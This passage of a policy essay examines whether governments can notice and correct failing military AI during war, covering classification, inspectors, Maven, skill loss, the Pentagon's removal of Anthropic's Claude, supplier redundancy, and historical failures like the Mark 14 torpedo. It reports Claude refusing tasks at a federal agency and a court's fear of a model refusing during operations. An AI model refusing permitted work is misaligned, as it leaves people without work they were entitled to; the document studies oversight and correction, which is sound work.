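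Fedorov's dismissal as defense minister in July 2026 tested how much pressure citizens could exert. *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative* (Farrell, 2026) reports that thousands of people protested for weeks to have him reinstated, and that in August he challenged the wartime political order by calling for elections. By late September he was still out of office and raising money for military technology. Ukrainians could still protest, but the president did not give way even though he needed their service.

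Fedorov's new project aims for the first killing of an enemy soldier by a humanoid robot within six months. Within a year he wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry. Even after an attack by robots alone, nobody considers the ground taken until soldiers stand on it. Almost all the robots have a human pilot, usually connected through Starlink, and people in the field have to recharge, reload and repair them. If an army runs *M* machines and each needs *s* people to pilot and maintain it, it needs

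*N* = *M* × *s*

people in total. Greater autonomy lowers *s*, but an army that halves *s* and doubles *M* needs just as many people as before.

Russia's call-up of 300,000 men in September 2022 led hundreds of thousands of others to leave the country. In the following years Russia relied mainly on volunteers, who received large signing bonuses, and it also used prisoners and North Korean troops. It paid to avoid another call-up, which suggests that even an autocracy still needed some consent, but it gave the volunteers no say over the war.

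### What governments still need, and how to tell if they stop

The opposing case is that war still depends on people for much more than infantry. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and lenders trust the government partly because it can collect these taxes. Building and maintaining weapons takes engineers, mechanics and factory workers. Ukraine could not have kept fighting without weapons from allied countries, whose voters elect the governments that send them. Defending a country's own territory also requires far more of its people than a distant air campaign does. These needs make a sudden end to the bargain unlikely while most people still earn taxable wages.

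Some of these dependencies give power to very few people, though. The military's reported use of Claude against Iran, despite Trump's order to drop Anthropic, suggests that an important supplier can be hard to replace, which gives the company and its staff leverage. Governments can borrow against taxes on AI companies' profits as readily as against taxes on wages, so the public's importance as taxpayers depends on the civilian economy as much as on the war.

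If recruits stayed away, workers struck and taxpayers protested during a long and costly war, and the government neither changed its terms nor fought any less effectively, it would no longer need their cooperation. A small army alone would not show this, since the United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with well under 1 percent of its population in uniform. In Ukraine, the sign would be robots that hold ground, followed by an end to generous contracts and to the government's caution about drafting the young.

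Comparing countries would help show whether military automation leads governments to cut benefits or political rights. If it does, governments that automate their forces most should make these cuts sooner than similar governments that still rely on conscripts, such as those of Finland and South Korea. If concessions continue at the same rate in both groups, either the theory is wrong or governments now have some other reason to grant them. The comparison could take decades, because rights and taxes have changed slowly since the mass army declined, and a government could stop needing its people long before its laws reflected the change.

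## What wartime secrecy hides from the people who could notice a problem

Citizens can withhold cooperation from a government only over things they know about. The time it takes someone to notice a problem, *n* in the condition for correction, depends on who can look for it. Classification affects each kind of observer differently.

| Who might notice | What they normally see | What classification leaves them |
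|---|---|---|
| Users | Wrong results in their daily work | The same view, but few people they may tell |
| Inspectors and auditors | Records, staff, test data | The same access if they hold clearances, but often no right to publish |
| Courts | Evidence from both sides | Whatever the government agrees to produce |
| Legislators | Budgets, testimony, site visits | Closed briefings, sometimes for leaders only |
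| Journalists | Documents, interviews, the scene itself | Visible damage, and insiders willing to risk prosecution |
| Outside researchers | The system, or data about it | Almost nothing |

If each group independently notices a fault at an average rate of *λ* a month, the average time until somebody notices is

*n* = 1 / (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … + *λ*₆)

Suppose each of the six groups would take a year on average to notice a problem alone. All six together would take two months on average, while users and inspectors together would take six months. These figures assume that the groups notice problems independently, but legislators often learn from journalists and journalists from users, so silencing users can also deprive the other groups of information.

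Secrecy can also hide an ordinary mistake. In 1948 an American B-29 carrying secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed in Georgia. The widows of three civilian engineers sued, and the Air Force refused to show its accident report even to the judge. The Supreme Court sided with the Air Force in 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, without reading the report. When the Air Force declassified it decades later, readers found little about the equipment but learned that the Air Force had not installed heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. In 2005 an appeals court declined to reopen the case, partly because details of how the aircraft worked could have had military value in the early 1950s.

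A family suing over an AI-assisted strike would face the same obstacle, and a judge would have little law to apply. American law makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where the military can use AI in choosing targets, according to *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026).

### Problems that fall between compartments

Even people with clearances see only part of a secret program. Officials divide it into compartments and admit each person only to those their job requires, so that a single spy cannot give everything away. As a result, a fault may go unnoticed if recognizing it takes facts from two compartments.

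Wartime secrecy nearly caused a disaster at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb program, purified uranium. Most of the staff did not know what the material was for. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a visiting colleague saw workers moving a uranium solution in tanks and realized that purified uranium handled the same way could set off a nuclear reaction. The Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that water sharply reduces the dangerous amount. Feynman got permission to explain the physics to the plant's engineers, who redesigned the process. They avoided an accident because someone who knew both facts happened to visit.

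At Minab, too, an analyst's record of changes at the school never reached the planners, though as far as anyone knows, the cause was poor data management rather than secrecy.

AI could help here, because software with access to every compartment could compare records that no single person is allowed to read in full. But then only the software would have access to the whole program. If it missed a conflict between records, no human would be able to catch the error, and people would find it hard to take the job back without giving up the secrecy.

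### A censor who accepted appeals

President Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on December 19, 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor. EBSCO's *U.S. Office of Censorship* describes the office's work as partly voluntary and partly mandatory. The office examined mail and cables crossing the border, and military censors read what reporters wrote in combat zones. At home, newspapers and radio stations censored themselves under a published code.

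The Office of Censorship's *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1943) told stations to ask of each item, "Is this information of value to the enemy?" It covered weather forecasts, troop and ship movements, sinkings, and experiments connected with war production. Stations could report general progress in making planes or tanks, but were to avoid figures for particular weapons. A station could therefore say that aircraft production was behind schedule, but not how far behind production of a given bomber was.

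During the Second World War, if a general or a local official made a request that seemed unreasonable, a radio station could appeal to the US Office of Censorship, which complained that too few stations did. The office's director, Byron Price, worried that people would use the war to keep embarrassing stories out of the papers "for their own reasons", according to a wartime news report reproduced in *America at war!*. He also said that no agency, including his own, could order a newspaper not to publish something.

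The code was less tolerant than Price's remarks suggest. It discouraged air-raid news that played up "horror or sensationalism", which has more to do with morale than with military secrets. The office could also remove foreign-language broadcasters from the air if it judged their connections dangerous. Still, the press had a published rule, an official to appeal to and considerable freedom to report failures in the war economy.

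### The Truman Committee and the bomb

In March 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman of Missouri to investigate defense contracts. It held hundreds of hearings, many of them public, and followed up complaints from workers and contractors. In 1943 it reported that a Wright Aeronautical plant in Ohio had shipped defective aircraft engines and that Army inspectors had let it happen. The Army later convicted three officers of neglect of duty. The committee also pressed the Navy about its tank landing craft, and the Navy replaced its design with a better one by the New Orleans boatbuilder Andrew Higgins.

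The Truman Committee is the best evidence that a democracy can expose and fix serious failures during a total war. But Truman deliberately kept it away from strategy and tactics. Under that rule, a similar committee today could investigate Palantir's contract for Maven, but probably not how officers use it to choose targets. Truman also depended on workers who could see a cracked casting and were free to write to a senator about it.

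Truman's investigation did not extend to the atomic bomb. Under Secretary Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) recounts that the committee decided to visit the project's plant near Pasco, Washington, and the War Department refused. War Secretary Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop his questions, according to the National Constitution Center. Truman learned the full story only after he became president in April 1945.

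Congress funded the atomic bomb with almost none of its members knowing. In 1944 leaders put $800 million for the project into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson, who traced the money, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew, about 1.5 percent of Congress. She found no sign in the floor debates that anyone asked about the item. When Speaker Sam Rayburn realized that one of the lawmakers who knew had told a journalist, he told the journalist that a good American would not write about it, and the journalist didn't.

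Patterson wrote his memorandum in February 1945, when the project employed about 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion. Representative Albert Engel, who checked military sites for waste, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project, although he supervised some of its money. He then suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being". Those figures might have helped Engel spot an overpriced road, but not judge whether the project was sound or safe.

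Many people think this secrecy was justified, since the United States feared that Germany was building a bomb too. But it also kept people living downwind of Hanford, the plant that Truman's committee could not visit, from knowing how much radioactive iodine the plant released into the air in the 1940s and 1950s. They learned the extent of it only in 1986, when the government released thousands of pages of records. The bomb's existence had been public since August 1945, so for most of those forty years the secrecy was not protecting that fact.

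The Manhattan Project's secrecy was also imperfect. Officials opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*. The article also describes the project as the template for later secret programs, which compartmentalized information, hid their budgets and gave Congress minimal notice.

### Who can test AI on a secret network

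On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put advanced AI models on its classified networks for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (DefenseScoop, 2026). It left out Anthropic because of their dispute over limits on military use (Martin, 2026). The approval covers networks for secret data and a more restricted tier above them, though some of the companies were still finalizing contracts (Breaking Defense, 2026).

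Kane and Chaudhry point out that the number of AI companies cleared for the most classified networks rose from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff, testing facilities or lawyers. They add that Trump's Memorandum 11 does not name an office to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. The Pentagon had already cut its weapons-testing office.

Outsiders can test the commercial versions of these models. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Newer models may do better, but such tests are weak evidence of how a model performs on intelligence reports that the testers cannot read. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested models by agreement with their developers, but no independent body appears to have published results for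 an advanced model working inside Maven on classified data.

Inspectors with security clearances can examine secret programs. By law, the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has access to whatever personnel and records the office needs. According to the Department of Defense OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024), inspectors began assessing in September 2024 how well the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, had integrated Maven into its work and supplied it to the armed forces. They finished on February 10, 2026, eighteen days before the strike on the school in Minab.

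The Pentagon classified the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026), and the public listing withholds even the text of its one recommendation. Outdated information about a site led to the strike on the school, but nobody without a clearance can tell whether the inspectors had warned about old records. In June, the Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announced that inspectors would check the status of open recommendations from five earlier reports, including the Maven evaluation.

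Inspection by people with security clearances is also slow. The Maven evaluation took 17 months, while Hegseth wants new models in use within 30 days of release. By the time inspectors finish, commanders may be using a different system from the one inspected.

### A database that never opened

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian deaths and learn from those that happened. In May 2026 its inspector general judged that seven of the plan's eleven objectives were mostly complete by February 2025, but that none were fully complete by the deadline at the end of September that year (Department of War OIG, 2026).

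In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed deep cuts. Hegseth announced no decision, but much of the department acted as if he had approved the cuts. The Army stopped funding a shared system for recording civilian harm, which had been on track to open on October 1, 2025. The committee in charge of the plan stopped meeting. By March 2025 one command had largely given up its staff and functions for this work.

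The war with Iran began five months after the database was due to open. The Intercept (2026) reports that on the day the review came out, the American commander of the war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The article notes that the abandoned database could have helped. Someone would still have had to investigate each report, though, and many of the people who did that had left too.

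These cuts came a year before the war, so the war did not cause them. The plan was already having problems before the cuts. Hiring was slow, and the committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024. The review shows that the Pentagon entered the war with fewer people able to notice civilian deaths, but it gives no evidence that the fighting reduced their number further.

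The review also shows that inspectors can publicly criticize the military during a war, though officials redacted parts of the text. But inspectors cannot compel a change. The under secretary for policy rejected the call for a plan to ensure that the department complies with the law on civilian casualties, and both of the review's recommendations remain unresolved. The inspectors showed their preliminary findings to the Joint Staff in July 2025, seven months before Minab, but the public did not see the findings until May 2026. Just Security adds that the previous inspector general was abruptly dismissed during the review, that replacing him took nearly a year, and that his successor's past ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence. A former official at the Pentagon's civilian-protection center told The Intercept that the review was a "whitewash".

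### What outsiders can see

Journalists quickly established the basic facts about Minab. Within two weeks, the New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had provisionally blamed American forces, and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to ask whether Maven had picked out the school, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). A ruined school is hard to hide, but any role software played in choosing the target leaves no trace at the site. In September, three senior Democratic senators were still asking Hegseth to give inspectors unrestricted access to the case.

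Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the senators raised an aborted operation to intercept a target at sea, which officers had reportedly prepared using intelligence that contained AI-generated errors. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, two House Democrats raised what appears to be the same incident in October, saying that a ship had been misidentified and that the error could have started a war with China. The senators sit on the committees that oversee intelligence, the armed forces and defense spending, yet their letter cites press reports. They may know more than they can say, since citing the press lets them raise a matter without revealing a classified briefing. They also ask whether there have been other undisclosed failures.

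Public knowledge of AI targeting in Gaza depends even more on insiders. Israel has a military censor, and during the war it barred foreign reporters from Gaza except on army-escorted visits. Most of what outsiders know about the 20-second approvals came from a few anonymous officers, whose account of Lavender appeared in April 2024, six months after the war began. They mainly described the war's first weeks, so outsiders could object only after the army had used the system on a large scale.

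### Hiding things from the enemy and from overseers

Secrecy can slow the handover to AI as well as its correction. Slow clearances, slow approval of classified computing facilities and refusals to share data all delay adoption. In the terms used earlier, secrecy lengthens both *H*, the handover time, and *n*. The Pentagon is now trying to shorten only *H*, through Hegseth's seven-day rule on data refusals and the May agreements, neither of which lets in any new observers.

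A government has good reason to hide how far its radar can see or which targets it will strike next. Hiding failures is harder to defend, but an enemy can often exploit those too. If Iran learned that Maven had mistaken a cheap decoy for a missile launcher, it would build more decoys. Governments therefore can't decide what to keep secret just by separating capabilities from failures. It is more useful to ask whether someone with clearance, outside the chain of command that made the mistake, knows about it and can force a correction. A judge, an inspector and a few legislators from both parties could learn about the error without Iran finding out.

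The case for keeping a failure from the public also weakens once the military has fixed it. After Minab, CENTCOM and Palantir changed how Maven checks old intelligence, so an enemy would gain less from learning how the old version failed. Officials still planned to hold the inquiry's report until after the November elections. They may have had other reasons for the delay, but Americans will vote without the report, and Iran already knows where the missiles landed.

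## How the ability to work without AI is lost

A government that finds a fault in an AI system still has to get the work done some other way. In the condition for correction, *r* is the time it takes to restore human or alternative control. When an office first installs a tool, *r* is about a day, because the staff still know the old way of working and have everything they need for it. *r* grows as the office adapts to the tool, often without anyone deciding that it should.

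### From a convenience to a necessity

Skilled people are often the first thing to go. A manager whose team suddenly has half as much to do will move some of its members to other jobs, or not replace those who retire. Military staffs lose experience even without cuts, because American officers typically change posts every two or three years. If a share *τ* of a staff leaves each year and the newcomers learn only the software, the share who have ever done the job without it after *y* years is

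(1 − *τ*)^*y*

When a third of a command's officers leave each year, 30 percent of those who knew how to work without AI are still there after three years and 13 percent after five, even if none of them has forgotten how. The command could recall some of the departed officers, but it would have to find them and persuade their new commanders to release them.

The organization also switches off its old systems. The six to ten data systems that Maven replaced were already software, so replacing them did not by itself move any decision from people to AI. But staff can restart a retired system only if someone keeps paying for its servers and supplying it with current data, and Croxton does not report whether the Pentagon has done this for any of them. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, prefers to license commercial software rather than own it, so that the department does not have to worry about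 development. If a license ends, the department may have no system left to run.

Then managers rewrite the procedures. Stanley says that the most successful organizations change how they operate instead of automating what they already do. Commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked, and he thinks they need to rethink how they make decisions. The advice is sensible, since a fast tool saves little time inside a slow procedure. But a staff that follows it cannot easily stop using the tool, because the new procedure has no step where a person does the tool's job.

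Some managers require staff to use AI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who says staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in, because the official wants them to learn a new skill. Staff can still write the first draft by hand, but the rule gives them no reason to.

Annett and Giordano, of the US National Defense University, write in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that as AI takes over sorting and ranking, an operator moves from making decisions to supervising them, and asks fewer questions the longer the system performs well. They call these effects measurable but give no measurements. The best evidence for them comes from other professions.

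### How quickly skills fade

The best-known measurement comes from four Polish medical centers. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021 the centers began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but only for some examinations. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after it (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

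The fall is probably real, since the margin of error puts it between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, but AI may not have caused all of it. The centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that a heavier workload could also have made doctors miss more. The study gives this some support, because even with AI the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it three months earlier, although such tools usually raise detection. Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors may have searched less hard because they had come to expect a prompt, and that habit might reverse within weeks.

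Randomized experiments avoid the workload problem, though they mostly test learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those with an ordinary version did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints written with teachers largely avoided the harm. In a 2026 trial by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterward, against 67 percent for the others. These results are relevant to the newcomers in the staff calculation, who may never acquire the skill that their predecessors are losing.

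Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control skills were mostly intact, even though many seldom practiced them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. If planning staffs are similar, officers who lose their software will still be able to fill in a strike order but may struggle to work out what should go in it.

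### When the work outgrows the staff

Retraining can bring a skill back, but it does not help much if the work has meanwhile grown beyond what the staff could do by hand. If *N* people each work *H* hours a day and need *a* hours to complete one item without AI, the share of a daily volume *V* that they can handle is

*N* × *H* / (*V* × *a*)

In the Army exercises described earlier, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in 2003. If the comparison is fair, 20 equally skilled people without the software could do about 1 percent of the work, or ten targets a day instead of 1,000. If it exaggerates the saving tenfold, they could do 100. Either way, they would need hundreds or thousands of trained colleagues to match the pace they had with the software. An office that keeps all its staff and uses AI to triple its output can face the same problem,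 because without AI it would produce only a third as much.

In peacetime, returning to manual work may be tolerable. A tax office that does so builds up a backlog and annoys the public, but an army that does so may face an enemy that has kept its software. Suppose AI lets each of two opposing armies plan three times as many operations a day. Neither gains an advantage in speed, but if one gives up its system, it will plan a third as many operations as the other. They would be level again if both gave up their systems, but armies at war can hardly arrange that. Each therefore has a reason to keep using a system it distrusts.

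The argument is strongest when both sides use AI and fight at a similar pace. It is weaker for the air campaign against Iran, in which the United States could have struck fewer targets each day without falling behind. A commander can always reduce *V* by attempting less, but in a war for survival that may mean losing ground or soldiers, and the commander has to answer for the decision. Slowing down would not look like the better choice until a faulty system had done visible harm.

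### Two fallbacks that worked

Ukraine's electricity distributors recovered from a cyberattack on December 23, 2015 because they could still operate their equipment by hand. Hackers, whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military intelligence officers, took over control-room computers at three companies and opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to around 225,000 customers. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely. Crews drove out and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterward.

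The utilities could still work by hand because their networks were only partly automated, not because they had kept this ability as insurance. The breakers still had manual controls, and the crews were used to operating them. The work was also manageable, because a few dozen crews can visit 30 substations in an evening. American specialists who studied the attack warned that more heavily automated grids might take longer to recover.

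The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s because satellite positioning was easier and far more precise. Celestial navigation uses a sextant and an accurate clock to find a ship's position from the stars. The Navy began teaching it to ships' navigators again in 2011, and the academy followed in 2015, partly because an enemy could jam the satellites' signals. The academy needed only about three hours of class time. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so instructors and course materials still existed. A star sighting places a ship within a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile, so the Navy regained only part of the capability that satellites provide.

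Neither case involved AI, and both concerned tasks that people had once done at the required volume. For an AI system that summarizes a million intercepted messages a day, there is no earlier manual method to return to. Without the system, its users could only choose a few messages to read.

### Removing Claude in the middle of a war

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 was an unplanned test of whether a military can withdraw an AI system while using it to fight. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

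That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was therefore largely about who would set the limits. Hegseth said that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic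 could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a use remotely, so the limits existed only in the contract.

On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier that might, for example, sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the American military reportedly used Claude in the attack.

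For months, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic while treating it as a danger. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company pointed out in court that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while barring other contractors from using it. Amodei had offered to help remove the model if the Pentagon preferred another vendor.

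The six months ran out in late August. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) gives September 30 as a later deadline. The Pentagon confirmed only in early October that it had stopped, a little over seven months after Hegseth's order. That is nearly six times the length of the 38-day air campaign.

Accounts differ on what happened in between. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that people familiar with the matter told the BBC the military was still using Claude within Maven, and in operations against Iran, the week before the October announcement. Both could be partly true if most Maven users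 had switched models while some kept Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay shows such systems are "not just plug and play".

The technical work probably required less than seven months, since officials were also running a war and their deadline was months away. But the seven months are a poor guide to how long it would take to return to human work, because the Pentagon replaced Claude with similar models. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, the military gave up little by switching.

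War also influenced the lawsuits. In April, the appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under a different statute from the California court, refused to suspend the designation. It was reluctant to manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

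On September 25 that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but found it reasonable to fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The Pentagon's evidence included refusals at an agency that Lin's ruling identifies as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic fixed the problem. The government also claimed that Anthropic had said a potential operation would break its terms, but Amodei had said publicly that the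 company never objected to particular operations.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026), a law firm's critical analysis, notes that the court excused the lack of a hearing before the designation partly because the Iran war began within days. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The ban covers only defense work. In late October, Anthropic announced a discount for other federal agencies and for state and local governments (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026).

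It is reassuring that elected and appointed officials could order a widely used AI system out of the military during a war and have the order carried out. The speed is less reassuring, because if Claude had been proposing bad targets, a seven-month removal would not have finished until the main campaign was over. The officials' reason is also a concern, since they removed Claude because its maker wanted to limit what people could hand over to AI.

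### One supplier or any supplier

Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake because any company can fall behind, a reason that applies whatever Anthropic's views are. The May agreements were meant to end that reliance by raising the number of vendors on the most classified networks from one to eight.

Suppose each supplier has a chance *q* of being unavailable when the military needs it, and there is a separate chance *c* of an event that stops them all, such as the loss of a shared data center. With *k* suppliers, the chance of having no AI is

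*c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*^*k*

If each supplier has a 10 percent chance of failing independently (*q*) and there is a 2 percent chance that all suppliers fail together (*c*), relying on one supplier leaves an 11.8 percent chance of having no AI. A second supplier lowers this to about 3 percent. Eight lower it to about 2 percent, and adding more cannot lower it below that. When all suppliers fail together, only people who can work without AI can do the job.

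A second supplier also helps little when the first model is available but wrong. At Minab, the fault was in the records, and any other model that read them could have repeated it. Some of the eight companies, such as Oracle, mainly provide computing rather than models.

Palantir supplies Maven's platform, whichever model the military uses in it. *War by Other Means* (Severini, 2026) argues that planning software like this is hard to replace, or even to audit, without its developers, because much of the necessary knowledge stays inside the firm. Maven grew from a $70 million contract into a $1.5 billion program, with nearly $800 million going to Palantir. Suppliers can also raise prices during a war. Severini writes that a dispute with SpaceX over subscription tiers doubled the cost of each drone during the Iran war. He doubts that the government could solve these problems by seizing a company,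 because the employees who make it valuable might leave.

He also recalls that Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested. The program survived by finding other companies, and did so again in 2026. Being able to replace a supplier makes it seem less urgent to keep people who can do the work without AI. An official who can switch models in a few weeks will find it hard to justify keeping hundreds of analysts in reserve, even though they would be useful when a new model cannot fix the problem.

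### Who would pay for a fallback

Keeping people able to work without AI means paying them to do some tasks more slowly than software would. A staff that works one day a month without its software spends about 5 percent of its time on practice. If *C* is the yearly cost, *q* the chance that the software fails in a given year and *L* the loss that a practiced staff would prevent, the practice is worthwhile when

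*q* × *L* > *C*

War raises all three. Cyberattacks and jamming make failure more likely, and failure leads to deaths. But *C* also rises, because every hour is urgently needed for something else. A commander bears *C* immediately and with certainty, while *L* may never arise or may fall on a successor.

The Pentagon's own rules also discourage practice without AI. Under Hegseth's January memorandum, exercises without AI risk a budget review, so a commander who spends one practicing without Maven could lose money for it. The department could remove this penalty simply by counting a drill in which the AI fails halfway through as an exercise that includes AI. Stanley's public position makes this less likely, since he calls "the way we've always done it" the riskiest course of action. He may be right about everyday work, but old methods can still be worth keeping in reserve.

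The suppliers earn money from use, so they would gain little from such drills. Civilian employers have even less money to spare. A Ukrainian company that cannot fill its existing jobs will not keep extra clerks in case its software fails. Even if it could afford them, it would have to persuade the government to exempt them from the army for work the software already does.

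## Whether war exposes failing AI systems or removes the time to correct them

An office that keeps practicing without its software uses some of its spare capacity for checking and correcting itself. War uses up that capacity, which should make a failing system harder to correct, but it also produces failures that are hard to ignore. The Second World War and the 2003 invasion of Iraq offer well-documented examples of both effects, though the weapons involved were much simpler than today's AI.

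### Slack and tight coupling

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March defined slack as the difference between the resources a company has and the payments it must make to keep its workers, managers, suppliers and owners from leaving. Companies build up slack in good years and use it in bad ones. In a 1981 article on measuring slack, L. J. Bourgeois described it as a cushion that lets an organization adapt to pressure and change its strategy. A targeting staff with slack has someone free to phone the analyst who logged a change at a site, and can wait a day for a new photograph.

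Cyert and March also thought that organizations mostly look for better methods when something has gone wrong, which they called problemistic search. A company that meets its targets seldom examines how it meets them. Their theory therefore supports both sides of the argument about war, since failure starts the search for a correction and slack provides the resources for it.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both tightly coupled and complex will sooner or later have serious accidents, however careful the staff. In a tightly coupled system, such as a nuclear reactor, each step follows quickly from the last in a fixed order. Operators cannot easily pause or substitute something else, so they have little room to correct faults. In a complex system, small faults interact in ways operators do not expect.

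War tightens the coupling between military operations. In peacetime, a staff that doubts a target can set it aside. On the first night of an air campaign, dropping one strike may disturb several others, because planners have timed bombers, tankers and jamming aircraft to work together. Software tightens the coupling further when one program's output goes straight into the next.

### A torpedo that ran too deep

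Combat tests a weapon better than peacetime trials do because the enemy is trying to defeat it and troops use it far more. According to a Naval Submarine League account, the US Navy probably fired more torpedoes with live warheads in December 1941 than in its entire previous history.

Submarines mainly used the Mark 14 torpedo, which cost about $10,000, roughly as much as a fighter plane without its engine. To save money, the Navy tested it with a lighter practice head that made it float so crews could recover it. Crews also set practice shots to pass under the target ship, and nobody checked how far under. *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official wartime history of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the Navy's weapons, says that the magnetic exploder had only one destructive test before the war, in 1926.

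*Torpedo Versus Torpedo* (Cox, 2017) reports that on December 24, 1941, the submarine Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets and missed with all of them. Other captains had similar results. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance first blamed the crews. The torpedoes had three defects, each of which had helped hide the next, and finding and fixing them took until the autumn of 1943.

The first defect was that the Mark 14 ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. It measured its depth by water pressure, but water flowing past a moving torpedo presses less on most of its side than still water would. This error grows with the square of the speed, so it was almost twice as large at 46 knots as at 33. The recorder used to check depth during tests also measured pressure, at a point with nearly the same error, so the two instruments gave matching readings. Both were accurate in a tank of still water.

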